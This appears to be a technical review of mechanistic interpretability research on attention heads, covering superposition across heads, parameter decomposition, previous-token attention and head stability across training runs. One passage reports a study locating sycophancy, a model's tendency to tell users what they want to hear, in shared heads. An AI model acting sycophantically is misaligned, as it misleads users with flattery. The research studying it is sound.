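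Several other methods learn features that each write along a single direction. They can separate unrelated behaviours in one head, but Luger and colleagues point out that they split a behaviour such as copying, which needs many output directions, into many features. Matching queries to keys may need many dimensions too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), performance dropped when the learned heads had fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weights themselves into interacting parts.

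A small overall error doesn't guarantee a small error in attention. Suppose a token's vector is $(10, 1)$ and an SAE reconstructs it as $(10, 0)$, which captures 99% of the squared length. But if a head reads only the second coordinate, the token's entire effect on the attention score is in the error term.

Neighbour distance minimisation has no reconstruction error, because a rotation preserves the whole vector. But the method requires orthogonal subspaces, and in GPT-2 small their sizes must be multiples of 32. A yes-or-no variable that needs one dimension will therefore share its subspace with other information, and a variable that overlaps with another may be split between two subspaces.

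## Computations spread over several heads

A transformer can divide one computation among several heads, or use one head for parts of several computations, because each layer adds its heads' outputs together and later layers receive only the sum. The methods described so far mostly look for a subspace inside one head, assuming that the computation happens there.

A head with an unreadable attention map might have several functions, or it might perform one part of a computation that is spread over several heads and makes sense only as a whole. It is hard to tell which is true in a language model, because nobody knows in advance what the model computes. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 study, avoids this problem by using transformers trained on artificial sequences, for which theory specifies the computation exactly.

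### Independent factors, shared heads

The sequences come from factored processes, in which several hidden processes run side by side and each token records all their outputs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five such processes. Three had three possible outputs each and two had four, giving 432 possible tokens. The model saw each token only as an arbitrary number, with no indication that it combined the outputs of five processes.

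To predict the next token, the model has to track what can be inferred about each process from the sequence so far. This takes two numbers per process, or ten in all, whereas tracking every combination of hidden states jointly would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Shai and colleagues found that, over training, 95% of the variation in the residual stream became concentrated in about ten dimensions. Each process had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

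*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that, even with subspaces this cleanly separated, heads in trained models may specialise in one factor, combine with other heads to update one factor, or contribute to several factors at once. The arrangement depends on the process, the number of heads and the course of training. Menary and colleagues' theory gives the conditions under which heads could each use a separate subspace, but a model that meets them can still share its heads between factors.

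The reason is that the task constrains only a sum. Let $P$ be the projection onto one factor's subspace. The layer's update to that factor at token $i$ is

$$\sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, P\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Theory fixes this total but not what each head adds to it. And although a head has only one set of attention weights per token, its OV matrix can write to several orthogonal subspaces at once.

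In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a case that needs two heads. They trained one-layer models on a single process with three hidden states. In theory, a token $n$ places back should affect the prediction in proportion to $\zeta^n$, where $\zeta$ depends on how often the hidden state changes. If it changes often enough, $\zeta$ is negative, so the effect alternates between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so a model with one head predicted worse. In a model with two heads, the heads solved this problem by writing in opposite directions.

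Suppose $\zeta = -0.5$. Each head's entry below is its attention weight multiplied by the size of what it writes, with a minus sign for the head that writes in the negative direction.

| Tokens back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required total | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| First solution, positive head | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| First solution, negative head | −0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
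| Second solution, positive head | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1625 |
| Second solution, negative head | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.225 | −0.1 |

In the first solution, each head attends to every second token, and its attention map is easy to read. In the second, both heads attend to all tokens and produce the same totals as in the first, but neither map makes much sense alone. Piotrowski and colleagues report results consistent with the first solution, but the task does not rule out the second.

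*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention to deal with unreadable attention maps. It is a number that combines the attention weights with what the heads' OV matrices write into a given subspace. In the example, a measure like this would recover the required total from either solution.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between heads and subspaces in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Three forms of sycophancy relied on largely the same heads. The form with the most compact representation in the residual stream had no dedicated head, but adding its few main directions reproduced nearly all of the behaviour.

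### Attention-head superposition

Researchers had already suspected that models spread attention over heads the way they spread features over neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) presented an early toy model of this, based on a limitation of single heads. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay". One head can't fix this error, but several together can. If there are more such patterns than heads, the patterns can't each have their own head.

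Jermyn, Olah and Conerly returned to the problem in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, using a simpler version with two heads. One head made the usual prediction and the other cancelled it where it was wrong. This was a poor example of superposition because the heads had divided the task cleanly, in a way the researchers hadn't thought of. A computation spread over several heads can look like superposition just because researchers have split it into the wrong parts.

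Olah still thought that heads can exhibit superposition, though probably in a somewhat different way from neurons. Unlike a neuron, a head can have several unrelated functions without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head writes along many directions and can use different ones for different functions. Luger and colleagues found a head that handles line widths, years and long words, but they don't know whether it shares those functions with other heads.

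Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported the first sizeable test in a language model in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a dictionary of 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature moved between tokens using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

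This result favours computations spread over heads, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a mixture can subtract one head's pattern from another's. That gives each feature more freedom, even if the model itself doesn't combine heads that way. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They also trained a dictionary on the values from two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. If that reflects shared computation, even a whole layer may be too small a unit.

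### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, drop the assumption that heads are units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each part reads how much of the direction $v_c$ is present and writes that amount along $u_c$. Unlike the terms of an SVD, the parts need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The parts and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

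Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so training also favours sets in which the model needs few parts at a time. A second network uses the activations to assign each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. One penalty lowers these importances, and another discourages parts that the model needs on many tokens, so that unrelated functions don't end up in one part.

The model must also keep working without the parts marked as unimportant. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each part by a number $m_c$ anywhere between its importance $g_c$ and 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The predictions should hardly change for any combination of these numbers. They cannot try every combination, so they use random ones and ones that an optimiser has chosen to damage the predictions as much as possible.

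Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant under a simpler test. An adversary that removes only one shifts the output by 5, so the method has to mark both as important. The two sides in the dispute over DAS disagreed about whether a layer did nothing or contained cancelling effects like these.

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Keeping only six parts, each multiplied by its importance, raised this to 0.895. One group of these parts carried the information that a princess is female, and the other responded to "lost" and favoured a pronoun. But when an adversary could bring back any mixture of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts chosen to withstand such attacks still gave 0.443. The six parts can produce the prediction when the others are removed,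 but they leave out whatever normally suppresses rival predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model themselves. It has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six 128-dimensional heads, and uses rotary position encoding. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, with an average of 205 per token. Allowing the decomposition more parts didn't increase the number it used, whereas sparse dictionaries trained on the same model kept splitting their features as they grew.

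The decomposition is far from perfect. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71, and keeping only the parts with an importance above 0.1 raises it to 2.95. The original model reached that loss after about 11% of its training. The decomposition also fails if the adversary searches for long enough. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, where 0 would mean no change. Some parts still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or against it.

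### Attention scores as a sum over pairs of parts

The query matrices of a layer's six heads can be stacked into one matrix with 768 rows, 128 for each head. A part of the stacked matrix reads one direction but writes into the queries of all six heads, and the same is true of keys. So, leaving out the remainders, head $h$ has

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_c^h v_c^T, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_d w_d^h z_d^T$$

The reading directions $v_c$ and $z_d$ are the same for every head. Only the written vectors $u_c^h$ and $w_d^h$ differ. With rotary encoding, the QK matrix for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

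$$(W_Q^h)^T R^{\,j-i}\, W_K^h = \sum_{c,d} v_c \big[(u_c^h)^T R^{\,j-i} w_d^h\big] z_d^T$$

and multiplying by the two tokens' vectors gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,d} (x_i \cdot v_c)\, \big[(u_c^h)^T R^{\,j-i} w_d^h\big]\, (z_d \cdot x_j)$$

Each term depends on how strongly the attending token matches a query part and how strongly the attended token matches a key part. The bracket depends on the head and the distance but not on the text.

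For example, suppose the attending token matches a query part with strength 2 and every available token matches a key part with strength 3. Consider only the fastest rotation, 1 radian per token, and suppose that for a token $n$ places back, the bracket is $\cos(n - 1)$ in head A and half that in head B.

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in head A | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | −2.5 |
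| Contribution in head B | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

The same pair of parts makes both heads favour the previous token. With only one rotation, the peak would recur about six tokens further back. A real head adds up many rotations with different speeds, whose contributions can peak together at one distance and mostly cancel elsewhere.

### Previous-token attention across heads

In the small model, head 1.1 and several other heads in the same layer give substantial attention to the preceding token. Head 1.1 is a previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention there. Heads of this type have often looked like the clearest case of a head with one function.

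The decomposition of this layer uses only 15 query parts and 48 key parts. The largest query part is important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key part on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. It is largest in head 1.1 but follows the same pattern in other heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the query part. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, whereas removing any other query part made no visible difference. This test alone doesn't isolate the pair, because the query part also interacts with other key parts. But when they subtracted only the pair's term from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens also disappeared.

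Almost every token matches both parts, so the pair carries little information about content. The rotation selects the token, as in the positional heads of Gemma 7B. Several heads here use the same two reading directions, so examining only head 1.1 would reveal the right directions but not that the rest of the layer uses them too.

It is less certain that the heads perform a single computation. Five heads could each have learned previous-token attention separately and happen to read the same nearly constant direction. The training penalty would still favour one shared part, because the penalty is lower for one part than for five. Large weights in several heads are therefore weak evidence of a single computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The removal test shows that the heads depend on a common input, but not that the model needs them to act together.

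Looking at what the heads copy might help settle this, because if they all copied the same information, the extra heads would be redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, weighting directions by how much the activations vary along them. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly more. This fits the idea that the heads divide the work, together copying more of the previous token's information than one head could. But the differences from random are small, and nobody has tested what each head's copy does in later layers.

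### Punctuation and "it is"

The query part behind previous-token attention also pairs with another key part, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key part is important on 16% of tokens. The pair makes heads attend to earlier syntax boundaries. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to ones a few tokens back, and head 1.2 attends only weakly to very recent ones.

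The query part therefore has no single function to label. It is present nearly all the time, and the key part determines whether the head attends to any recent token or to a recent comma. The evidence for the boundary pair is weaker than the evidence for previous-token attention. It comes from the weights and from the pair's contribution to attention on sample texts, and the researchers did not report a test in which they removed the pair. Information about the last boundary could help a model close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace whether it is used this way.

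A third behaviour, detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are", happens almost entirely in head 1.3, with a little in head 1.5. One query part responds to forms of "be" and to similar verbs such as "seems" and "remains". It pairs with two key parts, one for "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

The query part also responds to "is" in "she is", but this response is seldom useful there because neither key part responds to "she". The detector is also crude, and a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

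Even in this one layer, some functions belong almost entirely to one head, while others are spread across most of the heads. A method that assumed the same arrangement for every function would describe some of them incorrectly.

### The case for heads as units

Heads remain useful units partly because different methods keep finding the same ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) applied a new search method to GPT-2 small and found seven heads specific to the IOI task. Six of them, including inhibition heads, name movers and a backup name mover, were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The seventh was head 8.3, which Merullo and colleagues had found when searching for components that a name mover reads from.

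Specialised heads also recur in different models and on different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for the circuits that Pythia models use to copy repeated text, separately for common and rare tokens. The core shared by all of a model's circuits included every induction head in the model with 1 billion parameters and seven of eight in the model with 410 million.

This is good evidence that training tends to produce heads with recognisable functions. It is weaker evidence that the head is the best unit to study, because these analyses start from whole heads. If several heads share a computation, the analyses will list those with the largest effects and miss those that each contribute a little. A head can also be reliably associated with a function while performing only part of it, as head 1.1 is with previous-token attention.

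### Stability across training runs

If the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, training the same model again could divide the work among the heads differently. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual heads change between training runs. The researchers trained 26 model designs from different random starting points. Each design with two, four or eight layers had 50 runs, and each 12-layer design, which matched GPT-2 small, had five.

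Head numbers mean nothing across runs, so they matched heads by behaviour. They compared a head's attention weights on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. The head's stability is the average over the other runs:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{h'} \; \operatorname{mean}_p \cos\!\big(A_h(p),\, A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Here $A_h(p)$ lists all of head $h$'s attention weights on prompt $p$, and $A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)$ lists those of head $h'$ in run $n$. In an eight-layer model, stability averaged almost 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper models generally, the middle layers were the least stable. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's performance, though the correlations were small and noisy.

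A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem, because unrelated heads can also score highly. If one head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.99, although they agree only on the first token. Attention sinks make such cases common. Heads in early and late layers also resembled others in their own layer more closely than heads in middle layers did, which makes a good match easier to find. This difference, rather than less consistent training, may explain part of the dip in scores in the middle layers.

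The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, as we would expect if training determines the heads' combined output but not how it is divided among them. However, Bali and colleagues used a different measure for residual streams than for heads, one that ignores rotations of the space, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no effect on prediction. It also reduced the size of the heads' outputs. In the example with alternating signs, the second solution adds contributions in one head and cancels them in the other, so it needs larger outputs to reach the same total. Weight decay may make heads more stable by discouraging such solutions, which leaves fewer ways to divide the computation between heads.

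A subspace found in one head of one training run may therefore have no exact counterpart in another run, even if both models represent the same information. The largest models in this study had 124 million parameters, and most had far fewer. The study compared attention patterns and did not test whether the directions that heads read are more stable than the heads themselves.

### From a small model to larger ones

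The evidence for shared previous-token attention comes from one layer of a four-layer model. That model has only six heads per layer, so it may have had to share them among behaviours more than a model with dozens would. A larger model might have a dedicated head for each common behaviour, or it might learn so many more behaviours that it shares its heads just as much. Jermyn and colleagues' results from an 18-layer model suggest sharing, but they are averages over many features and don't identify a particular shared computation.

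Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspected that large models spread attention behaviours over several heads, but they had no confirmed example. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. Previous-token attention in the small model doesn't qualify, because the map of head 1.1 is readable by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues use "attention head superposition" more narrowly than some researchers, for layers that perform more computations than they have heads. They don't claim to have shown this.
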